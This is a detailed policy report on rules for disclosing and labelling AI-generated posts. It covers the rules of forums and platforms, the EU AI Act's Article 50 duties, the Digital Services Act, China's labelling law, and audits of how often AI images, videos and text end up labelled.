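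Wikipedia's editors can nominate a suspected AI article for speedy deletion under a policy from August 2025, and they can restrict what a persistent offender may edit. But the new policy warns that some people naturally write like a model, and restricting an editor requires more than "stylistic or linguistic signs", according to TechYes (2026). The recommended test is whether the text meets Wikipedia's ordinary content rules, which other editors can check by following the sources. Newsletters and forum posts rarely have an equivalent test, because much of what people write there is opinion or personal experience.

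### The text rules side by side

| Platform | What the rule covers | What readers see | Who applies it | Sanction | Safeguard for the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Text that a model wrote or substantially revised | A block that names the model | The author | Automatic rejection of posts that score too high | Can ask moderators in advance |
| EA Forum | New posts with more than a little AI text | One of three labels, or none | The forum, using Pangram | None for the label; weak posts lose visibility | Can check a draft and dispute the label |
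| Substack | Text over 100 words, if a reader scans it | A percentage and any statement by the author | A reader, using Pangram | None | Can switch scanning off or report a mistake |
| LinkedIn | Posts classified as slop or low quality | No public label | LinkedIn, with members' reports | Reduced reach | Gets a private notice |
| Reddit (whole site) | Automated accounts | An "App" label on the account | Reddit or the developer | Restriction or removal of accounts | Can confirm that a person is behind the account |
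| English Wikipedia | Article text that a model wrote or rewrote | No label, because the text is banned | Other editors | Deletion, or limits on the editor | Style alone is not enough evidence |

LessWrong and the EA Forum have the rules closest to mandatory disclosure, and both are small forums with attentive moderators. Their experience may not transfer well to a site the size of LinkedIn, which has more than 1.3 billion registered users and can't settle hard cases by private message.

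### Image and video platforms require labels, but not on text

The big image and video platforms more often require users to declare AI use when they post. Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the rules of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in early August 2026. YouTube's requirement covers the use of AI to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". TikTok's covers AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people, and creators can satisfy it with a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of the built-in label. Instagram's is the narrowest of the three, because it applies to photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not to still images. X offers a label but doesn't require users to apply it, although it prohibits some kinds of manipulated media.

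None of the four platforms requires a label on plain text. A creator can have Claude write the caption for a real holiday photograph and doesn't have to disclose it on any of them. But if she writes a script herself and has a realistic AI-generated presenter read it in a video, she has to label the video on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

All four also add some labels automatically. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram look for signals from their own AI tools and for provenance data in the file, while X doesn't explain its method. TikTok and X show all their labels on the post, but YouTube and Instagram put some in the description, one or two clicks away.

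These rules depend on realism, so they can't simply be extended to writing. A cartoon dragon doesn't need a label on YouTube because nobody will mistake it for a recording. But a person could have written any fluent essay, so a rule that covered "realistic" text would cover nearly all text. That helps explain why text platforms have tried other criteria, such as how many of the words came from a model, whether the post is any good, or whether a person runs the account.

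A wider survey suggests that only a minority of platforms labelled AI-generated content in 2025. Gao and colleagues, whose results Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, read the policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June of that year. About two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content, but only 18 labelled it. The others relied on measures such as existing moderation rules, extra restrictions on certain content, or limits on earning money from it. Platforms that did label differed widely in what creators had to disclose and where the label appeared, and only a minority described how they identified AI content.

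The count of 18 is probably out of date, because it predates all the text rules in the table and platforms often revise their policies. For example, a British parliamentary briefing in January 2026 found that X had no AI-labelling measure apart from Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to one another's posts, but X had a label by August. The count also doesn't measure how many platforms required anything of people who post text, because it would include a platform that labelled only video.

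### One essay on five platforms

Suppose the forum member who used Claude to turn a dozen bullet points into an essay, and then changed a few sentences, posts it on five platforms to reach as many readers as possible.

On LessWrong, a user who posts an essay written by Claude has to put it inside a block with Claude's name on it. She can add her own introduction outside the block. If she is new to the site, the moderators will probably reject the post even if she labels it correctly. If she is an established member, the post can go up, and votes and comments will show her whether anyone wanted to read it. If she leaves out the block, the site's scan for AI-written text will probably reject the post. If she rewords the essay enough to pass the scan, she still breaks the rule, but the moderators may never find out.

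A writer who posts an AI-written essay on the EA Forum doesn't have to declare anything. She can save a draft, wait a few seconds and see which label the forum will attach, most likely "Mostly" or "~Entirely". She could then rewrite paragraphs in her own words until the label changes. This might make the essay more her own, or she might only learn which phrases affect the detector. If the moderators think the essay lacks substance, they move it off the front page.

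Substack leaves most of the decisions to her and her readers. She can publish the essay without a statement, and readers won't learn that she used Claude unless someone scans it. If a reader does, a high AI percentage will appear next to any explanation she has written. She can prevent this by turning the scan off, but some readers will guess why.

LinkedIn doesn't label the essay either, but it may limit how many people see it. If its software classifies the essay as slop, or enough members consider it slop, LinkedIn may show it only to her direct contacts. She will then find a private notice in the post's statistics, while her contacts see an ordinary post under her name.

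On Reddit, the rules for AI-written text vary by community. A user who posts an essay written with Claude in r/writing breaks that community's ban on generative AI. In a community with no rule on the subject, she can post it without disclosing that she used Claude. She doesn't need an "App" label if she pastes the text in herself, but the account would need one if she wrote a program to post the same essay.

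The results change if she wrote the essay herself in Portuguese and used Claude only to translate it. LessWrong's moderators recommend this to people who aren't fluent in English, provided that the model translates word for word and doesn't embellish. They say such translations usually read well and don't set off their detector. The EA Forum's label would depend on how Pangram scores translated prose. On Substack, she could explain the translation in her statement. LinkedIn's software would assess how the English reads, regardless of who had the ideas. If the essay introduced her own open-source program, r/opensource's October rules would bar it solely because Claude translated it.

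## What EU law requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act also covers AI-written posts, but its duties fall mainly on companies that supply AI tools and on people who publish as part of their work. It requires very little of people who post outside their work, and they account for most AI-written posts. A platform that only hosts other people's posts doesn't have to label them under the Act.

Article 50 contains the transparency rules, which give providers and deployers different duties. A provider supplies an AI system under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. If reporters draft articles with Claude on their newspaper's instructions, the deployer is the newspaper, not the reporters. Companies and writers outside the EU have the same duties if they expect their output to reach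 people there. Four of the duties matter for online posts.

| Who must act | What they must do | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, Article 50(1) | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Chatbots, agents and other systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider, Article 50(2) | Add a mark that software can detect | AI-made or altered text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
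| Deployer, Article 50(4) | Add a label that people can see | Deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer, Article 50(4) | Add a label that people can see | Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for reviewed text | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles systems such as Claude, where one company supplies both the system and the underlying model.

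Article 50 leaves many of its terms open, so much depends on the guidelines that explain it. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers the translations. The text is in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

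### A mark that software can read

Under Article 50(2), a provider must mark what its AI system produces and give people a way to detect the mark. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty covers content that mixes human and AI work. Since 2 December 2026, it has also applied to systems on the market before August 2026.

A provider doesn't have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that don't alter a text's substance. The European Commission counts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation as exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Claude's translations carry a watermark even though they are exempt, so a moderator can't treat the watermark as proof that a user had a legal duty to disclose. The user may only have had a text translated.

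The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply, sets out the practical details for text. It normally requires companies that sign it to put two marks on images, audio and video: a signed note in the file and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry a note, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Many forum comments are shorter and may carry no mark.

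Detection tools must generally be free and open to anyone who might see the content, but the Code makes an exception for text. Because text watermarks are less reliable and a result may mislead people, companies may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need. Bontcheva and colleagues' examples don't include forum moderators, and neither do Anthropic's rules for access. The restriction is supposed to end when better methods arrive. Until then, even if EU law ensures that an essay carries a watermark, the forum where it appears may be unable to read it.

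A forum could use a detector that needs no watermark, as the EA Forum does with Pangram. The Code lets companies offer such detectors as an extra, but its drafters did not think the technique was mature enough to meet the Act's standard by itself.

### A label that readers can see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on some published text. The hidden mark isn't enough, because people won't notice it. A deepfake is an image, audio or video made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic person who never existed can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but it can go where it doesn't spoil the work, such as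 in the credits.

This definition of a deepfake excludes written text. A fabricated letter from a politician would need a label only if it met the Act's separate test for text.

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given to people no later than when they are first exposed to the content. A notice in the terms of use or several menus deep does not qualify. For text, the Code suggests putting the label above the article, near the headline or in the publication details at the start. It also allows a deployer to label only the part that AI wrote, as LessWrong does with its blocks.

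The EU label has to be visible without any action by the reader, so Substack's on-request scans and the labels YouTube puts in video descriptions would not be enough. Deployers can use a platform's labelling tool to comply, but they remain responsible if the label is too hard to see.

### Which texts need a label

The disclosure duty for text applies only if someone publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission explains each part of that test.

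A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Charging for access makes no difference, so a newsletter for paying subscribers counts. A message to a small private group or an article on a company's internal network does not count.

To inform the public, a text must convey knowledge, facts or opinions, so calling a piece commentary doesn't exempt it from the disclosure duty. The duty doesn't cover a very short text that conveys nothing of substance.

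Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, fundamental rights, security, health, the environment and consumer safety. They also include economic, financial, scientific and cultural developments that people may want to debate. A lifestyle website's article comparing diets for a disease qualifies, and so does a summary of a newspaper story about a town council decision. Fantasy novels don't qualify, and ordinary advertising copy does only if it makes claims about something like health or sustainability.

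This covers a large share of what people write on Substack, LinkedIn and the EA Forum. An essay about charity spending or the job market could easily meet all three parts of the test. Most such posts still need no label, because a person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it or because the author is posting in a personal capacity.

### Review by a person removes the duty

A deployer doesn't need to label a text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so reading it once for typos is not enough. Editorial control means a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Review by another AI system doesn't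 count, nor does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text.

The review also has to come after any substantive AI changes. If an editor approves an article and someone then asks a model to reformulate it, the exception no longer applies. A spelling correction after approval should not affect the exception.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The responsible person, company or office must be identifiable, with contact details that readers can easily find. This is difficult for pseudonymous writers, who may be willing to check a text but not to attach their legal identity to it.

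The Commission exempts providers from putting the hidden mark on AI translations, but some translations may still need a visible label. The Commission gives a reviewed AI translation of a human-written article as an example of text that benefits from the review exception, which implies that an unreviewed translation may need a label if it concerns a matter of public interest.

Under the exception, a reviewed article needs no label even if Claude wrote every sentence. This suits people who would judge a post by the care taken over it better than readers who want to know who wrote it. It also gives publishers a reason to check AI text, which is useful if the main danger is false information.

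Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether anyone reviewed an article. Under the Code, publishers without existing editorial procedures need a written policy that names the responsible person and describes how review works, but the Code does not require a record of each review. Readers therefore have no direct way to find out whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, generated by AI and carefully reviewed, or generated by AI and unlawfully left unlabelled.

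### Personal posts and the fake mayor

The Act does not apply to people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission (2026) interpreted this exclusion fairly narrowly in the draft guidelines it put out for consultation in May. The exclusion covered a family Christmas card with deepfakes of the household, but not a deepfake of the local mayor that someone made to criticise the mayor's policies and shared on social media. The Commission reasoned that a public deepfake that may affect debate on matters of public interest is not purely personal, even if nobody earns money from it.

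The July text dropped the example of the mayor and the reasoning behind it. The European Commission now lists individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media as an example of excluded use. It takes the same position on its question-and-answer page. So the Act does not require a resident who posts a fake video of the mayor in a personal capacity to label it. Defamation law and other rules still apply, and YouTube, TikTok and Instagram themselves require a label on realistic AI video.

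An activity is professional if it regularly brings in money or is part of someone's business, trade, job or freelance work. The rules also cover a person who acts for an organisation, through that organisation. They therefore apply differently to an economist who posts an AI-drafted article on LinkedIn for her bank and one who discusses the same topic on a forum in her spare time. Many cases will be less clear, because plenty of people post on LinkedIn partly to find clients, and researchers often discuss their field on forums without being asked to.

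The Court of Justice could still take the narrower view. In its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, it held that publishing personal data on an open website was not a private activity under the data protection law of the time. By the same logic, it might conclude that posting a deepfake to the whole internet is not "purely" personal. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes all personal non-professional use, without the word "purely". Until a court rules, the July guidelines are the best evidence of how authorities will treat personal posts.

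### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. According to the code, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and other groups. One section covers providers' hidden marks and the other covers deployers' visible labels. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to everyone within their scope. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have kept their commitments. Other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

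The Code offers deployers three free icons: "AI generated", "AI modified", and a plain "AI" icon with room for further details. Deployers can design a different label if the letters "AI" are its main visual element. In tests with people in several EU countries, designs with an explanatory word were noticeably clearer than the letters alone. Bontcheva and colleagues stress that the label describes how content was made, not whether to trust it.

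By 18 November 2026, the European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories to the deployer section are a mix of advertising agencies, small consultancies, news sites such as Delfi, and large organisations such as Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

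The big technology companies that signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency committed to less on written posts than their signatures might suggest. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, signed only as providers of AI tools. They promised to mark what those tools produce, which doesn't commit them to labelling what their users upload. TikTok, Reddit and Substack are not on the list of signatories. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, explains Meta's decision by the growing photorealism of AI media, a reason that hardly applies to text. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, also focuses on tools, connecting Google's signing to C2PA and to SynthID, Google's watermark.

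### What the Digital Services Act adds

A platform that only distributes content made by others is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't make platforms liable if they fail to. Their duties come mostly from an older law, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online services handle content.

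The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, X and Wikipedia in this group in 2023. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and lists some they might take.

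Article 35(1)(k), the item on that list that deals with fakes, describes prominent markings on images, audio and video that resemble real things and falsely appear authentic, along with an easy way for users to declare such content. The European Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, including skilful manual edits as well as AI videos. The item doesn't mention text. Because the list is not exhaustive, a very large platform could still decide to label AI-written posts if it thought they threatened an election, but the law doesn't directly require this.

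Some laws outside the EU put labelling duties directly on platforms. China's labelling law already does. From 1 January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in files. The act's duties for large AI providers, which cover images, video and audio but not text, are due to start on 2 August 2026.

The Digital Services Act is more useful to people who post text when a platform acts against them. Under Article 17, a hosting service of any size must give a user clear and specific reasons if it removes or demotes her post, stops her payments or suspends her account for breaking the law or the service's terms. It must state the facts it relied on, which rule she broke, whether it used automation, and how she can challenge the decision. Under Article 20, platforms other than small ones must also give her at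 least six months to complain, and they can't leave the decision on her complaint to software alone.

These rules make it harder for a platform to rely on a detector's score without explaining its decision, though they don't make the score more accurate. A rejection notice that gives only "AI content" as the reason would probably be too vague. It is less clear whether Article 17 applies when a platform only adds an unwanted label. The article does not mention labels, although the Commission's public database of moderation decisions includes a category for labelled content.

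### Five cases

A retired nurse writes about hospital funding on a public forum in her spare time. She gives Claude her notes and posts the resulting essay without checking the figures. The AI Act doesn't require her to label it, even though the subject is of public interest, because she is acting in a personal capacity. Anthropic still has to mark the text. If she posted the same essay as a spokesperson for a nurses' union, the union would have to label it or have somebody competent review it first.

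An influencer who earns a regular income from sponsored posts counts as a professional. If she publishes a video in which a realistic synthetic presenter tries out a face cream, she has to label it as a deepfake. The lighter rule for creative works doesn't apply, because the European Commission excludes synthetic influencers who just demonstrate a sponsored product. If Claude writes the caption, she doesn't need to label it as long as it is ordinary advertising copy. A caption claiming that the cream prevents skin cancer concerns public health, so it needs either a label or a proper review. A cosmetics company that paid for the campaign but had no say in how she used AI would not be a deployer.

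The newsletter writer in the third case sells subscriptions and covers health policy. If she asks Claude for an article on a new vaccination plan and publishes it after fixing only two typos, she has to put a label near the headline. The following week, she checks each claim in Claude's draft of another article against the official documents, corrects a wrong date and cuts a paragraph she can't confirm. That article needs no label if she knows the subject, accepts legal responsibility and gives her contact details on the site. The guidelines don't require a second person to review it. But she loses the exception if she then asks Claude to restructure the article and publishes the result without rereading it. Both articles probably contain the same kind of watermark, which doesn't record whether anyone checked the text.

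Article 50(1) covers automated accounts that reply to strangers. The company that supplies the bot must design it so that people learn at the start of the exchange that they are dealing with AI. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Reddit's "App" label may not be enough, because people can read a reply without opening the account's profile, and the Commission rejects ambiguous terms such as "assistant". The personal-use exclusion protects only deployers, so a hobbyist who builds a reply bot and launches it under her own name could have a provider's duties even if the bot earns nothing. An account that posts news summaries and never answers anyone is probably not interacting with people. If a business runs it, the text duty applies instead, since nobody will have reviewed the summaries. A person who copies Claude's replies into her own account is outside Article 50(1),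 because the AI isn't communicating directly with the reader.

A host platform that only distributes these posts has no duty under the AI Act to label them. It can have duties when it supplies its own AI. Text from a rewriting tool such as LinkedIn's "enhance your post" would generally need a mark, while the proofreader that is replacing it probably falls under the exception for standard editing. If the platform published an AI summary of the day's political discussions, it would be a deployer and would have to label or review that summary.

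The host can also set stricter rules than the law does. It could require the retired nurse to disclose her use of Claude and remove her essay if she refused, but it would then have to give her a statement of reasons. LinkedIn's duties are less clear when it reduces the reach of slop. If LinkedIn demotes a post for breaking its rules, Article 17 applies, and a private notice that the post may have seemed inauthentic seems insufficient. If its ranking system just places other posts higher, LinkedIn may only have to publish a general explanation of how the ranking works.

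## How much AI-made content ends up labelled

Most AI-made posts can go unlabelled even when a rule requires every author to disclose AI use. Researchers can estimate how often this happens with images and video by uploading test files and counting the labels that appear. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for written posts. The evidence on text consists of moderators' accounts, some counts from academic publishing and newspapers, and China's experience with a labelling law that covers text as well as images.

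### Author statements on the EA Forum

Some EA Forum members disclosed AI use when they didn't need to, while others understated what a model had done. The needless disclosures came partly from confusion about the rule, which applied only to text that a model had drafted. One member thought the default warning box was "scaring people into disclosing all forms of LLM usage", and realised what the policy required only while writing that comment. A careful author who is unsure whether the rule covers her loses little by adding a sentence, but could look dishonest if she says nothing and the rule does apply.

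This uncertainty extends beyond one forum. According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), many writers don't know when they are supposed to disclose, what a statement should look like or how to make one. Even experts' statements often don't match what people expect. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lets authors describe their AI use in their own words. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that almost half of these statements list tasks for which the authors did not use AI, the detail that survey respondents considered least necessary. Only 23% of the statements said that the authors took responsibility for the text, although 71% of respondents expected this.

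Letting authors word their own disclosures also helps an author who wants to play down a model's part, perhaps because she expects readers to think less of the post. "Substantially edited" has no fixed meaning, and only she knows how long she spent on the draft. If she writes that she edited the text and endorses it, she has technically followed the rule, and readers may trust the post more than they would have without the notice.

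Better design could reduce honest mistakes. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* suggests that a platform could track how a writer works with a model, including whether she pastes in generated text and barely changes it, and then draft a disclosure for her to correct. This would help a member who doesn't know what to write, but it would do much less about someone who edits the draft disclosure to overstate her own contribution, or who does all her work with the model in another window.

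The moderators' account is plausible, but their announcement doesn't include figures for how many posts carried a disclosure, how many should have, or how many were labelled correctly. They also used Pangram to decide who should have disclosed, so they would have missed any undisclosed AI text that Pangram failed to detect. Needless disclosures are much easier to notice because they appear at the top of the post. The moderators may therefore have underestimated how many people didn't disclose their AI use.

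### Journals and newspapers

Researchers have counted disclosures in academic papers. The earlier study of 75,000 research papers found a disclosure in only about 0.1% of them. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a much higher rate in a sample of engineering articles. It counted statements that named an AI tool and said what the authors had used it for in preparing the text. There were none from 2015 to 2022 and one in 2023, but they appeared in 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

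The difference is mostly due to one publisher. Elsevier asks authors to include a separate declaration about generative AI in the manuscript, and most of the disclosure statements come from its journals. The earlier study relied largely on open-access copies, whereas the engineering sample also includes subscription articles, some of them from Elsevier. This suggests that more people disclose AI use when the submission process asks them directly. A forum could do the same by adding a question to its post editor.

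The 3.7% is a share of all articles, including those whose authors never used AI, so it isn't a compliance rate and doesn't show that most authors answer truthfully. The rise since 2024 could come from more honesty, more AI use or more journals asking.

Newspapers are further from user-generated content, but some of their text comes from outside contributors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which Pangram employees helped to write, examined 250,000 articles and flagged about 9% of recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated. Rates were high for opinion pieces at top papers, particularly those by guest writers. The study recommends that editors collect a statement about AI use with each submission. Its results are therefore better evidence about voluntary disclosure than about how writers respond to a firm requirement.

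### Deepfakes on four large platforms

Labelling rates are easier to estimate for video than for text, because trained people can still recognise much AI-made video by looking closely. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching each platform for the same 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords concerned sensitive subjects such as elections, war and floods, and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts, using the European Commission's July guidelines to decide which were deepfakes.

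The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the sensitive keywords, and 14 of them (33%) carried an AI label. They call these labels platform-applied in the paper's abstract, but their count includes labels that creators had switched on themselves. So at most a third of these creators used the platform's labelling tool, and probably fewer, since platforms add many labels automatically. Counting disclosures in captions would barely change the result, because the researchers found only one.

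A missing label wasn't always a breach, since X doesn't require creators to add one. The sample is also small, and a result from only 43 deepfakes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The annotators counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged human or unclear carried an AI label.

Labels were much more common on posts found through AI keywords, since a creator who writes "madewithai" under a video isn't trying to hide that it was made with AI. Across all the AI-made or computer-rendered posts in the annotated sample, 58% had a label or some other visible disclosure, such as a watermark. Labels were least common on realistic fakes about politics and disasters, where viewers needed them most. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

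Across the full set of posts, creators had applied 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok, and the platforms had applied the rest. The researchers couldn't tell who had applied the labels on X or YouTube. Some creators might have labelled their videos if the platform hadn't done it first. Even so, a text platform that copied these rules would lose much of the automatic labelling, because most of it depends on signals in uploaded files.

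### Test uploads and lost provenance data

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well automatic labelling works by making 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools. On 21 September they posted the files from an empty account without declaring that they were AI-made, then checked for labels a day later. There were 59 uploads in total, because not every platform accepts every type of file.

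The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. The AI tools did not cause most of the failures, since 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free checking software could read. All four platforms recognised the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube missed the OpenAI files, although these files contained C2PA data, which both platforms say they look for.

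The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and tested them again. The platforms had removed most of the original provenance data, but not the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere may therefore upload a file with no apparent sign that it is AI-made, without meaning to hide its origin.

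The metadata that many services rely on to label AI content is easily lost before the first upload. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reports in its guide to AI labels that saving a video to a laptop could strip the metadata, and so could cropping. Its March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

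Platforms seem reluctant to make up for these gaps by penalising creators who don't declare AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 14 of the platforms it studied had rules on disclosing AI content, but enforced them more loosely than their rules on content that was already prohibited. Only Pixabay, a site for free images, and OnlyFans required users to disclose all AI-generated content. Behance and Flickr encouraged disclosure but didn't require it.

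### Why the audits disagree

Earlier audits produced quite different numbers. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics looked at the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the AI content on TikTok had a label. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was only three of the 13 AI posts found there.

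In *Agentic AI Accounts*, the same group (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) then followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI videos. Of the posts from August and September 2025, 55% had no label. Creators had disclosed AI use on about 42%, either with TikTok's label or in the description, and TikTok had added its own generic label to 1.38%. Only a tenth of the creators labelled everything, while about 30% labelled nothing. The rest labelled some of their posts, so they evidently knew how to add labels, and confusion about the rule can't be the whole explanation for the missing ones.

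Indicator, by contrast, measured only what platforms did automatically. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. The March 2026 audit used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 of 105.

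| Audit | AI content in the sample | What counted as a label | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, June 2025 | AI images and videos among the top results for 13 hashtags | A label or an AI hashtag | About half on TikTok, 3 of 13 posts on Instagram |
| AI-focused accounts, August–September 2025 | Posts from 354 TikTok accounts | A label, or a disclosure in the description | About 43% |
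| Test uploads, March 2026 | More than 200 files from three companies' tools | Automatic labels | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Keyword search, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on sensitive subjects | A label from the creator or the platform | 33% |
| Test uploads, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools | Automatic labels | From 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

The audits measured different things, so the last column doesn't show a trend. The testers deliberately didn't disclose that their uploads were AI-made, so their results measure only how well platforms read files. The other audits' results also depend on whether creators disclose honestly. AI Forensics counted all AI content, including cartoons that TikTok doesn't require anyone to label, while the 33% covers only realistic fakes. An account that openly posts only AI videos also has less reason to hide that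 they're AI-made than someone passing off a fake flood as news.

A platform's score also depends heavily on which AI tools are tested. IPTC (2026), a press-industry body that maintains a standard for photo metadata, explained the March scores by comparing which signals each platform read. Google and OpenAI used C2PA, while Meta AI recorded AI use in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA but not ordinary photo metadata, so it detected everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. If Indicator had left Meta's tool out of its test, LinkedIn would have scored 100%.

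In March, Instagram read ordinary metadata but apparently not C2PA. By September it was labelling files from Gemini and OpenAI, so it had probably started to read more signals. In 2026 YouTube began labelling AI videos automatically even when creators didn't disclose, and moved the labels to where viewers would notice them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards. Automatic labelling seems to have improved during the year, but the data can't support the comparisons needed to measure exactly how much.

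### China's law covers text and ordinary users

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are the strongest test so far of whether a legal duty produces labels, because they apply to AI companies, app stores, platforms and users. They cover text, according to the English translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). The retired nurse would therefore have to declare the AI-written essay on a Chinese forum, although EU law requires no label for it.

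AI companies must put a hidden note in every file's metadata, and must also add a visible label to output that could confuse the public. Users who publish AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or conceal a label, or offer tools for doing so.

Platforms must check what users upload and sort AI content into three categories:

- Confirmed: the file's metadata contains the hidden note. The platform tells readers that the content is AI-generated.
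- Declared: there is no hidden note, but the user has said that AI made the content. The platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated.
- Suspected: there is no note or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI. It tells readers that it suspects AI generation.

The wording for declared content is cautious because the platform has only the author's word that she used AI. In all three cases, the platform must also write a note into the file so that the next platform can recognise the content.

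A pasted essay has no metadata, so a platform can't put it in the confirmed category. A chatbot can add a visible notice at the start or end of its answer, but the user can leave that line out when she copies the text. Chinese law covers much more than the EA Forum's old rule, but for this essay it also relies on an honest author and a detector.

### What enforcement has achieved in China

The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reviews nearly ten months under the new rules. Major platforms quickly updated their user agreements. Weibo, which resembles X, gave users a way to tag their own posts and a button for reporting other people's unlabelled AI content, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described an abundance of unlabelled AI videos in February 2026. In early June, after further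 crackdowns, the Oxford review still found many obvious examples on WeChat and on Rednote, an app for sharing photos, videos and short posts. These observations come from people browsing the apps, so they show that obvious cases were getting through but can't be used to estimate what share of AI content was unlabelled.

Some of those videos never had metadata that Chinese platforms could use. According to ChinaTalk, only Chinese AI companies have to add compatible metadata, but clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular on Chinese social media. Other videos are hard to classify, such as some Rednote clips in which the hill or building is real but the clouds drift and change shape in a way that only AI would produce.

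Users can also remove the marks. OCPL found free software on GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao for stripping visible watermarks. Some AI companies supply output without a visible label, which the law allows if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The image and video tool Dreamina made this a benefit for paying customers. Those files must still contain the hidden note.

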